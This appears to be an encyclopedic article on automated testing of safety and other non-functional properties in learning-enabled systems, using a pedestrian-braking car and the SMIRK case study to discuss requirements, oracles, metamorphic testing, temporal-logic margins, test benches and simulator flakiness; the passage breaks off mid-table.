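# Automated testing of non-functional properties in safety-critical machine-learning systems

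## What is tested, and what a learned component changes

Automated testing of non-functional properties uses software to generate, run and evaluate tests of how well a system does its job. These properties include safety, response time, robustness, security, and memory and energy use. Makers of cars, aircraft, trains and industrial machinery need such tests because a correct output is not enough in these products. For example, a car may hit a pedestrian if the correct command to brake arrives half a second late.

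Engineers designed most of the methods to test conventional systems, in which people specified and programmed all of the behaviour. Many newer systems contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The most common kind is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with very many adjustable values called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. A learning-enabled system is a complete system, such as a vehicle or robot, that has at least one learned component.

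### A car that brakes for pedestrians

A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. Its camera sends images to a neural network, which detects a pedestrian standing in the lane 20 m ahead. Conventional software then commands the brakes. The distance the car needs is

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay between detection and braking, and *a* the deceleration. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 12.1 m. A delay of 0.3 seconds adds 4.2 m, during which the car has not slowed at all. The total is 16.2 m, so the car stops 3.8 m short of the pedestrian. (The sum leaves out the time that real brakes take to build up force.)

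At this speed the car covers 3.8 m in about 0.27 seconds. If the network misses the pedestrian for the first half second, the delay grows to 0.8 seconds. The car then covers 11.1 m before it begins to brake, and it reaches the pedestrian at about 7 m/s, or 26 km/h. A slow processor that added the same half second would have the same effect. If the network and the processor perform as before but a wet road limits the deceleration to 5 m/s², the car needs 23.5 m to stop and has only 20 m.

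### Why safety fits badly among non-functional properties

Functional properties are usually described as what a system does and non-functional properties as how well it does it, but the distinction is not clear-cut. In *On Non-Functional Requirements*, Glinz compared more than ten definitions of the term, found no agreement among them, and proposed defining a non-functional requirement as "an attribute of or a constraint on a system". Attributes cover performance, such as speed and throughput, and particular qualities, such as reliability and security.

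Whether a requirement counts as functional can depend on how it is worded. Glinz gives the example of a non-functional requirement that a system shall prevent unauthorised access to customer data. It stays non-functional if an engineer restates it as a probability of unauthorised access below 1 in 100,000. But it becomes functional if the engineer restates it as a rule that the database shall admit only users with a valid name and password, although its purpose is still security. Glinz therefore proposes classifying a requirement by the concern that led someone to state it, regardless of how it is worded.

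Safety requirements turn into functions in the same way. "The car shall not endanger pedestrians" describes how well the car drives, but it can be restated as a function, "The car shall brake when it detects a pedestrian in its path", which a tester can check like any other. This may explain why classifications have treated safety unevenly. *A systematic review of search-based testing for non-functional system properties* (Afzal, Torkar and Feldt, 2009) grouped it with execution time, usability, quality of service and security. The international model of software quality, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), has included safety among its nine main characteristics only since the 2023 revision.

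Safety also differs from most other non-functional properties because it belongs to a whole system in its surroundings, whereas an engineer can measure, for example, the memory use of one program on one processor. DNV's *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1* even denies that components have safety at all, since it arises from the way they interact. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, uses the example of a gun to distinguish safety from reliability. Firing a gun in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, is both reliable and safe. In a crowded shopping mall, the gun is just as reliable, but firing it is not safe.

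The wet road also changed the outcome for the car from a stop to a collision, although the network was the same. Testing the network alone can provide a useful measure of how often it detects pedestrians at 20 m, but whether that is often enough depends on the car's speed, tyres and brakes, the weather, and the people who use the street.

### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety concerned with freedom from unacceptable risk caused by the malfunction of electronic or software-controlled equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2004), gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor that cuts the power in time is a matter of functional safety because protection depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Heat-resistant insulation may protect against the same danger, but it is not a matter of functional safety because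 it does not respond to inputs.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that fails to slow for a person in its path. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers analyse the two separately because they lead to different requirements. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts for cleaning. Engineers analyse the hazard to determine what the protection must do. In this case, once the cover rises by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. They then assess the risk to determine how dependable that protection must be, based on whether the likely injury is a bruise or an amputation and whether the operator lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

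A function's required dependability is called its safety integrity, which engineers express as a level. IEC (2022) uses four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each covering a range of risk reduction. A SIL 1 function makes an accident 10 to 100 times rarer, and each higher level multiplies both limits by ten. For example, if an accident would kill one person about every 10 years without protection, a SIL 1 function that reduces the risk 80-fold would make it happen about once every 800 years, without making it less deadly. Carmakers and aircraft makers have their own scales, which use letters instead of numbers.

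Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, put the limit for the most critical systems on these scales at around one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, or one in about 114,000 years. They contrast this with the 99% accuracy considered excellent in general machine learning. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so 99% accuracy would mean about 1,080 wrong answers an hour. Most of them would do no harm, since the network may well detect a pedestrian in the next image after missing them in one. Accuracy alone therefore does not give the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

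### Hazards without a fault

Functional safety deals with malfunction, where equipment departs from what its makers intended. Some malfunctions are random, as when a chip degrades with age, and others are systematic, as when a programmer makes an error that is present in every copy of the product. But a system can also work as intended and still be inadequate for the situation it is in.

ISO (2022) treats this as a separate problem, called "safety of the intended functionality". In one of its examples, which is close to the running one, a car's automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard unnecessarily. The system's perception is not accurate enough for that sign in that place, even though there is no hardware fault or coding error. ISO calls the circumstance that sets off such behaviour a triggering condition, and the weakness it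 exposes a functional insufficiency. The insufficiency may lie in the technology, such as a sensor's limited range, or in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that was overlooked.

In the pedestrian example, the triggering condition might be low sun behind the person. The network detects people poorly in glare, so the car does not brake, and the pedestrian is harmed if the driver does not step in. A memory fault that corrupted the network's weights could cause the same collision, but revealing it requires a very different test. An engineer tests for the memory fault by deliberately corrupting the memory and observing how the system responds, and tests for the glare problem by varying the sunlight while leaving the system intact.

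ISO concedes that one could regard a functional insufficiency as a kind of systematic fault. The reason for keeping them apart is that functional-safety work takes the intended function to be safe and looks for departures from it, so it can pass a function that was never good enough. The remedies differ too. Repair restores the intended behaviour after a fault. After an insufficiency the maker has to improve the function, hand control back to the driver in time, or narrow the operating conditions: the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which the system is designed. (In driving, engineers call these the operational design domain.)

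ISO notes that the problem is particularly relevant to machine learning, and the braking example suggests why. A network that reports a pedestrian on weak evidence will miss fewer people but brake for more road signs. Both errors are hazardous, since a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind, and no setting eliminates both. A tester who checks only for missed pedestrians could therefore approve a car that often brakes unnecessarily.

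### The parts of an automated test

An automated test begins with a generated input. For the braking car, that input is a scenario, a description of events in which a program can vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's position and walking pace, the height of the sun, and the road's grip. The program may draw these parameter values at random, step through them in order, or use earlier results to choose the next ones.

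Next, a test bench, the combination of simulator, hardware and software that runs tests automatically, executes the scenario and records what the system does. The bench can run the network alone on stored images, but it has to simulate the complete car on a street to show whether the car stops.

A test oracle then decides whether the test passed, and choosing a good one is often harder than running the test. In functional testing, the oracle often compares an output with an expected value. For a non-functional property, it usually compares a measurement with a limit. The measurement is worth keeping because a run in which the car stops 3.8 m short and one in which it stops 10 cm short both pass, but an engineer would want to know which occurred.

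Everyone who uses the test results depends on the report. It has to give the scenario's parameters, the versions of the software and the trained network, the measurements and the verdict, in enough detail for someone else to rerun a failing case, such as a collision in the simulator, and check the result.

### Four assumptions that a learned component weakens

Testers can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs a system might receive. For conventional software, they rely on four assumptions to judge the test results and to reason about untested inputs. A learned component weakens all four, but the conventional code around it, such as brake-control software, remains as testable as before.

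The first is that a written specification states what each part must do, and the oracle follows from it. Specifications are a weak spot even in conventional systems. IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents, at chemical plants and on machinery, that traced 44% of them to the specification. A learned component lacks a full written specification by design. Engineers train a network to detect pedestrians because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe the training data as an implicit specification. If that data includes no people in wheelchairs, the omission isn't written down anywhere, so a reviewer has no clause to object to.

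The car as a whole must still meet the requirement to stop before it reaches the person, but the pass mark for the network has to change. According to the international quality model for AI systems, as quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, systems with machine learning "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A single wrong output, which in conventional code is a defect to find and remove, may be an expected error in a network, so the tester has to ask how frequent such errors are and whether they cluster where they do damage.

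Another assumption is that the structure of the code reflects its behaviour. A rule that the car brakes if the distance falls below a limit creates two paths through the program, and a tester can check that the tests have followed both. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, whether or not it shows a pedestrian, so one photograph of an empty road can exercise every line of the code that runs the network. The network's decisions depend on its weights, and no single weight corresponds to "pedestrian" or "glare" in the way that a line of code corresponds to a rule. Full code coverage therefore provides some evidence about the brake controller's behaviour but almost none about the network's.

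Testers also assume that similar inputs give similar outputs, which lets them divide the inputs into ranges and try a few values from each. The braking formula gives a braking distance of 12.1 m at 50 km/h and 12.5 m at 51 km/h, so nobody needs to test 50.5 km/h. Sudden jumps in a conventional program's output mostly come from limits that a programmer wrote, so a tester can find them in the code and test on either side. A network may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in another that differs by a little noise or a slight change of light, and nothing in the code marks where the output changes. Correct results on two similar inputs are therefore weaker evidence about the inputs between them for a network than for the formula.

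The last assumption is that changes have local effects. The quality model that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted includes modularity, defined as the capability to limit how far a change to one component affects others. Engineers who alter one module of a well-built program can concentrate their new tests on that module and its connections. They still need some care, since the incident study that IEC cites traced 20% of its cases to changes made after the equipment entered service. But if engineers retrain a network with a thousand added night-time images to improve detection in the dark, training may adjust weights throughout the network, including those on which daylight detection depends. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce networks that behave differently. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues point to research that makes training repeatable, and they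 note that a finished network can give the same output every time for the same input. This repeatability helps engineers reproduce a failure, but the new images can still affect daylight detection, so a daylight test that the old network passed is not evidence that the new one would pass it.

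## Turning a hazard into a measurable requirement and a verdict

The requirement that a car shall not endanger pedestrians does not specify what to measure, so engineers make it testable in steps. They start with a hazard and write a system-level requirement that addresses it. They then work out what the learned component must achieve, choose a quantity to measure, and write the test oracle that decides whether the component passes. An error at any step can make the verdict wrong, so an unsafe car can pass every test.

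The developers of SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system for a simulated car, published all of these steps. SMIRK is not meant for real cars. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its requirements, test results and safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When a radar reports an object on a collision course, a neural network decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, part of a "safety cage", rejects images that differ too much from the training data. If the object passes both checks, conventional software applies the brakes at full force.

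### From a hazard to a number

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated the missed pedestrian as more severe but ghost braking as much harder to control. A driver can still brake when the system does not, but cannot counteract sudden full braking.

One system requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split it into two requirements on the learned component. For the "if", the component shall identify the pedestrian whenever the radar's estimated time to collision is below four seconds. For the "only if", it shall reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car travels 78 m in four seconds, close to the 80 m within which most of the numerical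 limits apply.

These requirements apply only to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. *PCICF* (2025) describes extending SMIRK's image collection to groups of pedestrians, because one person alone does not represent a city crossing.

The team then set numerical limits and tested the component on simulated images of a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, all of whom it had kept out of the training data.

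| Measured quantity | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeds the limit on false detections, and the safety cage brings it below that limit. The verdict in the last row depends on which limit is used. The requirement as written allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, which the measured 2.3% exceeds, but Borg and colleagues checked the results against 3% and recorded a pass.

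The team calculated the percentages by dividing correct detections by the total number of images, including the roughly 4% that show no pedestrian, so even a perfect network would have scored only 96.3%. Counting only images with a pedestrian gives 99.9% for the network alone and 98.0% with the safety cage.

The 93% limit came from a worked example in AMLAS, a published method for building safety cases for learned components, and the team checked by experiment that SMIRK could reach it. The limit is therefore evidence of what the network can do, but it doesn't establish how many missed pedestrians would be acceptable.

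An engineer can instead work back from the hazard. The car in the running example, travelling at 50 km/h, stops 3.8 m short of a pedestrian 20 m ahead. If its network processes ten images a second, each missed image delays braking by 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 1.4 m. Two misses in a row leave a gap of about 1 m, and a third leads to a collision at about 2.5 m/s. The requirement should therefore limit how often the network misses three images in a row, and that limit has to come from the risk assessment.

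A limit on the share of missed images does not determine how often a network misses several in a row. If a network missed 7% of images independently of one another, it would miss three given images in a row about once in 2,900 times. If its misses came in long runs, because glare hid the same person for several seconds, it could miss nearly 7% of three-image sequences. SMIRK's limit on sequences of five images is therefore more closely related to whether a collision occurs than its limit on single images is.

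### What engineers can test on the component alone

In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) aimed to separate the quality attributes of a learned component from those of the system around it. They collected 163 attributes from three international standards and two studies, and merged them into 80 groups. For each group, they asked whether an engineer can test it on the component, whether it belongs to the system but places requirements on the component, or whether it concerns only the system. A group could fit more than one description. They judged that 44 groups can be tested on the component and that 10 concern only the system.

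Further merging left 30 attributes in seven categories: behaviour analysis, confidence, consistency, continued operation, maintenance and evolution, responsible AI, and security and privacy. Continued operation includes robustness, reliability, response time and resource use. An engineer can measure all four on a component once someone has set the limits.

Those limits often come from properties that the component does not have by itself. Lewis and colleagues give the example of co-existence, a product's ability to share an environment and resources with other products without harming them. Nobody can test a pedestrian detector for co-existence in isolation. But if the detector shares a processor with the brake controller, co-existence requires a limit on the detector's computing time, which is testable. Lewis and colleagues left out scalability for a similar reason, since it depends mainly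 on the infrastructure that runs the model.

The quality model lists "health and safety risk consideration" among the component's attributes, which is hard to reconcile with DNV's view that safety arises only from interaction. The definition also refers to the health and safety of the system's users. A pedestrian is not a user of the car, so a team that followed the wording literally would leave out the people SMIRK is supposed to protect.

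Lewis and colleagues asked 22 invited practitioners which properties they test, or should test, in machine-learning models. Predictive accuracy was the most common answer, with about 19% of the 128 responses, while latency, the delay before an output, received about 6%. The same people placed response time and resource use among the five easiest attributes to test, so difficulty does not seem to explain the gap. The survey is small, but a larger study of code suggests a similar pattern.

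Ali, Riganelli and Mariani (2024), in *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems*, examined 300 popular open-source deep-learning projects written in Python. They found test files in 232 projects and tests of the model itself in 128. They reported performance tests in only 28 projects (9%), although their counts for three frameworks add up to 38, and security tests in 1%. They relied heavily on file and folder names, so they may have missed some tests, and they did not select for safety-critical products. These testing habits still matter to makers of such products, who may build on open-source software, as the SMIRK team did for its pedestrian detector and safety cage.

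### Verdicts without a known right answer

In SMIRK's simulator, the test bench has access to the pedestrian's true position, so the oracle can compare the network's output with it. For footage from a real road, someone has to label each image first. For a complete drive, there may be no single right answer, since several ways of slowing down can be equally safe. A metamorphic relation avoids the need for one because it specifies whether and how the output should change when a tester changes the input in a known way.

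Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, explain the idea with a program that computes the sine of a number. A tester who does not know the sine of *x* can still run the program on *x* and on *x* + 2π, because the two results must be equal. In general, a relation has an input part and an output part:

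if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are related in the stated way, then *f*(*x*₁) and *f*(*x*₂) must be related in the stated way

where *f* is the program or system under test. The test fails if a pair of inputs satisfies the first part and the outputs do not satisfy the second.

For the braking car, *x*₁ might be a drive along an empty street and *x*₂ the same drive with a pedestrian at the roadside. The output part requires the car to go more slowly in the second drive. A car that passes the pedestrian without slowing violates this relation, even if it never comes closer than the permitted distance. Yousefizadeh and colleagues use relations to compare successive versions of a driving system and value them for catching such indirect signs of danger.

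Metamorphic relations also work on single images. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) describes a tool that inserts an object into a real photograph and checks whether the detector's other results stay consistent. The tool found tens of thousands of errors in commercial services.

Passing a metamorphic test is weaker evidence than passing a test with labelled images, because it shows only that the outputs are consistent, not that they are correct. A program that returns zero for every number satisfies the sine relation. Similarly, a network that misses a pedestrian both in a photograph and in a slightly darker copy satisfies the relation that the two results should match.

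The relation itself can also be unrealistic. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which deals with vehicles that share their sensor data, inserts an object into a scene and compares the detections before and after. It reports that requiring exact equality causes many false alarms, because detected positions drift slightly. A tester has to allow some tolerance, which for SMIRK could be the 50 cm that its requirements permit between a pedestrian's detected and actual position.

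Other relations hold only in certain settings. A relation about slowing in a school zone, for example, is invalid for a drive on a highway. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to derive relations from German and Californian traffic rules. Each relation has the form "given, when, then": given that the car approaches an intersection, when the tester adds a red light, then the car should slow down. Language models asked for relations directly often produce many invalid ones, so *AutoMT* has several models propose a relation for each rule, uses another prompt to check the proposals against the rule, and matches the chosen relation to the road type, weather and speed in the recording. Speed matters because a stopped car cannot slow down for an added red light.

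### A margin for a timed requirement

Many safety requirements have to hold throughout a run or by a deadline. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. It applies to signals, quantities recorded over time such as speed or the gap to a pedestrian. For each run it yields a margin, a number that says how far the run was from violating the requirement and that is negative if the run violated it. (Papers on the logic call this number robustness.)

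The calculation starts with a condition at one moment. If the gap at time *t* is *g*(*t*) and must be above a limit *c*, the margin at that moment is *g*(*t*) − *c*. If a quantity must stay below a limit, the subtraction runs the other way. Two operators then extend the condition over a period:

margin of "always" = the smallest margin at any moment in the period

margin of "eventually" = the largest margin at any moment in the period

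"Always" takes the smallest value because one bad moment breaks the requirement, while "eventually" takes the largest because one good moment meets it.

Suppose that the gap between the car and the pedestrian must always stay above 1 m, and that a tester runs three scenarios.

| Smallest gap in the run | Calculation | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 m | 3.8 − 1 | 2.8 m | pass |
| 1.4 m | 1.4 − 1 | 0.4 m | pass |
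| 0.6 m | 0.6 − 1 | −0.4 m | fail |

The car touches nobody in any of the three cases, but it violates the requirement in the last one. An automated search for failures can use the margin as the score to minimize.

An example of an "eventually" requirement is that the car's speed shall fall below 0.5 m/s within two seconds of detection. With the 0.3-second delay of the running example, the car has slowed to 0.3 m/s after two seconds, a margin of 0.2 m/s. With a 0.4-second delay, it is still moving at 1.1 m/s, a margin of −0.6 m/s. Yet the car with the longer delay stops 2.4 m short of the pedestrian and comfortably meets the requirement on the gap. An engineer who writes both requirements has to decide whether the deadline matters in its own right.

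Engineers can also combine requirements. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so an engineer can express a rule such as "whenever the time to collision is below four seconds, the car shall eventually brake within half a second". Margins in different units, such as 0.4 m and 0.2 m/s, can't be compared directly. Engineers have to scale each margin first, for example by dividing it by a typical value, and their choice of scale affects which requirement determines the combined score.

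The recording rate also affects how accurately a test measures the smallest distance between a car and a pedestrian crossing its path. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between records taken ten times a second, so the smallest distance may occur between two records.

The method works unchanged for learning-enabled systems because it uses only recorded signals, regardless of how the system produced them. But the signals must come from the test bench or an independent sensor. If the oracle calculated the gap from the network's own detections, a pedestrian the network missed would have no recorded gap, and the run could pass.

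### Thresholds and scores that mislead

An oracle can measure the right quantity but apply a poor threshold to it. Borg and colleagues checked whether SMIRK's network had found a pedestrian by comparing the network's box with the true box around the person. They divided the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and counted any result below 0.5 as a false detection. In one image the result was only 0.3, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian below a visible arm had stretched the true box. The oracle counted this as an error, even though the network had found a person and braking would have been right if that person were on a collision course. The team therefore used "false positive" only for the image tests and "ghost braking" for wrong braking by the car.

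Thresholds can also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 specialists in automotive perception and concluded that written accuracy thresholds often lag behind as teams retrain and change the models.

SMIRK's system tests had a more serious weakness in their pass criterion. The team ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, and a run passed if SMIRK began to brake. All 25 passed, although the car hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 15 m away and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s.

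In the scenario behind that second result, a car that braked at 8 m/s² from the start would still have hit the pedestrian at about 3.4 m/s. The recorded delay before braking was zero, but the team counted it from when the radar first estimated the time to collision at under four seconds, so it does not measure whether the radar's signal came late. Both runs would have failed a requirement that the gap always stay above 1 m, each with a margin of −1 m. The requirement would also have drawn attention to a third run, whose smallest recorded gap was 1 m.

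A single score can also hide a trade-off. Borg and colleagues chose between versions of their network by average precision, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects both missed and false detections. Within 80 m, adding the safety cage lowered average precision only from 0.9945 to 0.988. On the same images, false detections fell from 330 to 23, but missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972, so the cage added nine misses for every false detection it removed. All of the added misses were within 50 m of the car, where there is least time to correct them.

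Trading more missed pedestrians for less ghost braking may be defensible, since the team had judged that a driver can compensate for the first but not the second. But 2,546 of the 2,762 added misses were of the construction worker, compared with 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. With the safety cage, SMIRK missed the worker in 3.8% of his images and the woman in 0.13% of hers. Both rates are below the 7% limit, so the oracle would not flag the difference.

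These misses could also last longer than ordinary ones, because once the safety cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it. SMIRK braked in all four system tests with the construction worker, so those tests did not expose the problem. One engineer interviewed by Saeeda and Abraham described a stricter practice of calculating accuracy separately for each scenario and reporting the worst result.

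## Choosing an automated test bench and checking that it is realistic

SMIRK's developers ran all their system tests in a simulator. A pass in a simulator is evidence about a real car only if the simulated images, brakes and pedestrians are close enough to real ones. Engineers can replace simulated parts with real ones, but this makes the tests slower and more expensive. They therefore have to decide which parts must be real for the property they are testing, and check that the rest of the bench is realistic.

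### From a design model to the road

Most benches work "in the loop", meaning that the system's commands change the simulated world, which determines the next sensor readings. For example, if the car brakes, the pedestrian in the next image is farther away than if it had not braked, whereas stored images stay the same whatever the car does.

| Test bench | What the engineer tests | What it can reveal | Speed and cost |
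|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | A design model of the controller, such as a block diagram | Whether the planned delay and braking force are adequate | Often faster than real time; cheapest |
| Software in the loop | The actual program, compiled for a desktop computer | Safety across many scenarios, crashes, memory leaks | Cheap to run in many copies; detailed images slow it down |
| Processor in the loop | The program on the type of chip used in the car | Execution time, memory use, rounding differences | Needs the chip; exchanging data with the desktop computer takes time |
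| Hardware in the loop | The finished control unit with its connectors | Communication delays, overload, response to broken wires and voltage drops | Real time; each rig is expensive |
| Test track | The complete car, with a dummy pedestrian | Stopping distance with real sensors, tyres and brakes | Real time plus resetting; needs a site and a crew |
| Field test | The complete car in traffic | Circumstances that nobody thought to simulate | Slowest and most expensive; hard to repeat |

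A hardware-in-the-loop rig can run a ten-second scenario at most 8,640 times a day, because the control unit runs in real time. A track crew that needs ten minutes to reset the car and the dummy can do 48 runs in an eight-hour day. A team that tests software in the loop can do more runs by adding computers. But a desktop computer has a different processor from the car's, so its timing measurements are weak evidence of whether the car will brake 0.3 seconds after detection.

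Engineers developed this sequence for conventional controllers, and a learned component changes it in two ways. Training produces a network directly, so there is usually no separate design model to test first. Engineers often compress the trained network to fit the car's chip, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. Compression can change the network's outputs, so engineers need to repeat the detection tests on the chip as well as measure the network's speed there.

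The larger difference is in the inputs. Many conventional controllers read simple signals, such as pulses from a wheel-speed sensor, which a computer can imitate almost perfectly. But a pedestrian detector needs complete images. Even a hardware-in-the-loop rig that includes the real control unit has to feed the unit artificial images or show them to its camera on a screen. The rig can then measure the unit's response time accurately but give a wrong estimate of how often it misses people.

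### The parts of a test framework

Besides the simulator, engineers need software that prepares, runs and evaluates the tests. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) describes a framework that does this for CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator.

Its scenario description is a template that lists the vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles, map area, weather and traffic-light timings. A pedestrian, for example, has a body model, a start time and a path of points. The template uses basic terms like these so that different test-generation methods can share it. Two earlier testing tools depended on another simulator, LGSVL, and became hard to reuse when LGSVL's maker discontinued the simulator.

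A scheduler distributes the scenarios among several isolated copies of the simulator. Cheng and colleagues found that the number of scenarios completed in a given time grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. However, *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that simulations used to test Apollo, Baidu's driving system, became slower and less responsive as the number of test cases grew.

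Testers have many simulators to choose from. In *Towards a Review on Simulated ADAS/AD Testing*, Koroglu and Wotawa counted 181 in the literature on driver assistance and automated driving. An interface connects the chosen simulator to the system under test. In *Drivora*, this interface has one function that sets up the simulated world and another that advances it by one step and collects the driving commands. All 12 driving systems included in the framework use the same interface.

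This way of stepping through time can hide how slow a system is. Many simulators can pause the simulated world until the driving system responds. A network that takes half a second to process an image then causes no delay in simulated time, so the car from the running example stops 3.8 m short of the pedestrian, when a realistic simulation would show a collision. To avoid this, an engineer can measure the delay on the car's processor and add it to the simulation.

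The test oracle in *Drivora* checks each requirement, such as the absence of collisions. A separate score, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, guides the search for worse scenarios. The log records the simulated time, the state of every road user and the driving system's internal messages at each step. In one demonstration, a car stood still because its driving system had mistaken a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. This cause would be hard to identify from positions and speeds alone. Cheng and colleagues have so far published only demonstrations, not a systematic comparison of test methods.

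The same parts can control physical tests. *ACT* (Krishnan, Kim and Kim, 2026) connected a small educational robot to GitHub, a code-sharing service. When someone proposes a change to the code, the framework can load the new program onto the robot, operate the robot with motors, film the result and report a verdict. One motor presses the robot's bump sensors, and a moving platform tilts the robot to check its tilt sensor.

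Physical measurements vary, so Krishnan and colleagues had to balance quick tests against reliable verdicts. Their estimate of wheel speed usually settled after 40 to 60 seconds, so they observed the wheel for 60 seconds. They aimed to measure the period of a blinking light to within 0.5% over at least 20 blinks, with at most a 1% chance of an inconsistent verdict.

Their tilt test shows why engineers have to define a tolerance carefully. They allow a deviation of 5% but recorded a pass for a reading of 10.73 degrees at a true tilt of 10 degrees, which is 7.3% too high. A percentage of the true angle also makes no sense as a tolerance when that angle is zero, as one of the two angles was in every test.

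### Practice across industries

The European project VALU3S tried to reduce the time and cost of checking automated systems in several industries. It brought together 41 organisations from ten countries. Its 13 use cases included remote driving, car radar, traffic surveillance, an aircraft engine controller, an agricultural robot, and robots that assemble or dismantle products alongside people. Railway and medical-device companies also took part.

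The project's final evaluation, Kanak (2023), *Evaluation report including the evaluation of the improved V&V processes* (V&V stands for verification and validation), used 28 criteria, some for the testing process and others for the safety, cybersecurity and privacy of the demonstration systems. The partners compared numerical results with a baseline for each use case and also collected people's judgements of the new methods. The two kinds of criteria measure different things, since a team that halves its testing time has a better process but not necessarily a safer product.

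The use cases also need different benches. An engine controller reads mostly simple signals, so a hardware-in-the-loop rig can imitate its surroundings well. A robot that works beside people has to respond to how they move, which is harder to simulate, and a tester cannot deliberately put workers in danger. Most published studies of simulator realism concern driving, so engineers in other industries have less evidence about their benches.

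Carmakers also face a problem of scale. *Test Case Specification Techniques and System Testing Tools in the Automotive Industry* (2025), a review by researchers at Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, drew on 50 studies. It describes cars with at least a hundred electronic control units, functions with more than 6,000 requirements, and over ten million possible variants. A single function may involve several suppliers, each with its own tools.

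According to the review, testers often receive specifications late. They design tests from outdated requirements and, for signals that do not exist yet, use placeholders that they have to replace later. Because requirements and test cases are scattered across tools, teams also run the same tests unnecessarily on several benches. The review recommends tools that exchange data and link each test to its requirement. Only three of the 50 studies had no academic partner, so purely industrial practice may differ from what the review describes.

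### Qualifying the tools

A faulty bench can pass an unsafe car, so safety standards require evidence that engineers can rely on their tools. Engineers call this tool qualification, and the amount of evidence depends on the damage a tool error could do. IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, places tools in three classes. T1 covers tools whose output does not reach the product, such as a text editor. T2 covers tools that could fail to reveal a defect, including test benches. T3 covers tools that could put a defect into the product, such as a compiler. Railway engineers use the same classes.

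Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, the evidence a tool needs depends on whether an error in the tool could introduce or hide a fault and on how likely someone is to notice the error. A test bench therefore needs the most evidence when nobody checks its verdicts. In aviation, a tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it replaces or reduces work that the industry's standard requires.

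One way to check a test bench is to run cases with known answers. A simulated car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h must stop in 12.1 m, and a car with disabled brakes must fail the test. Krishnan and colleagues tested their framework this way, for example by swapping the robot's left and right bump sensors in the software.

Such checks can expose real errors. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) found a scenario in which a car in CARLA drove through a street barrier in every run, but the number of collisions the simulator counted varied between zero and five. A test bench relying on that count could mark a run as passed even though the car had driven through a barrier.

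Known answers do not establish that a simulator is realistic, because it can meet its own specification and still produce pedestrians that a network processes very differently from real ones. Engineers check realism by repeating runs, replaying scenarios in another simulator and comparing the results with physical tests. Regulators also require evidence that simulations are credible.

### Repeating the same run

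The simplest check is to run a scenario several times with nothing changed. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails under these conditions.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured how common flaky tests are, using two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, and four driving systems. For most set-ups, the study generated 1,000 random tests and ran each one ten times. It used 100 tests for Transfuser, a slow system that drives with a single neural network. The table shows the percentage of tests that both passed and failed across repeated runs.

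| Driving system and simulator | Minutes per run | Keeping to the lane | Distance from other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in controller, CARLA | 1.5 | 6% | 7% |
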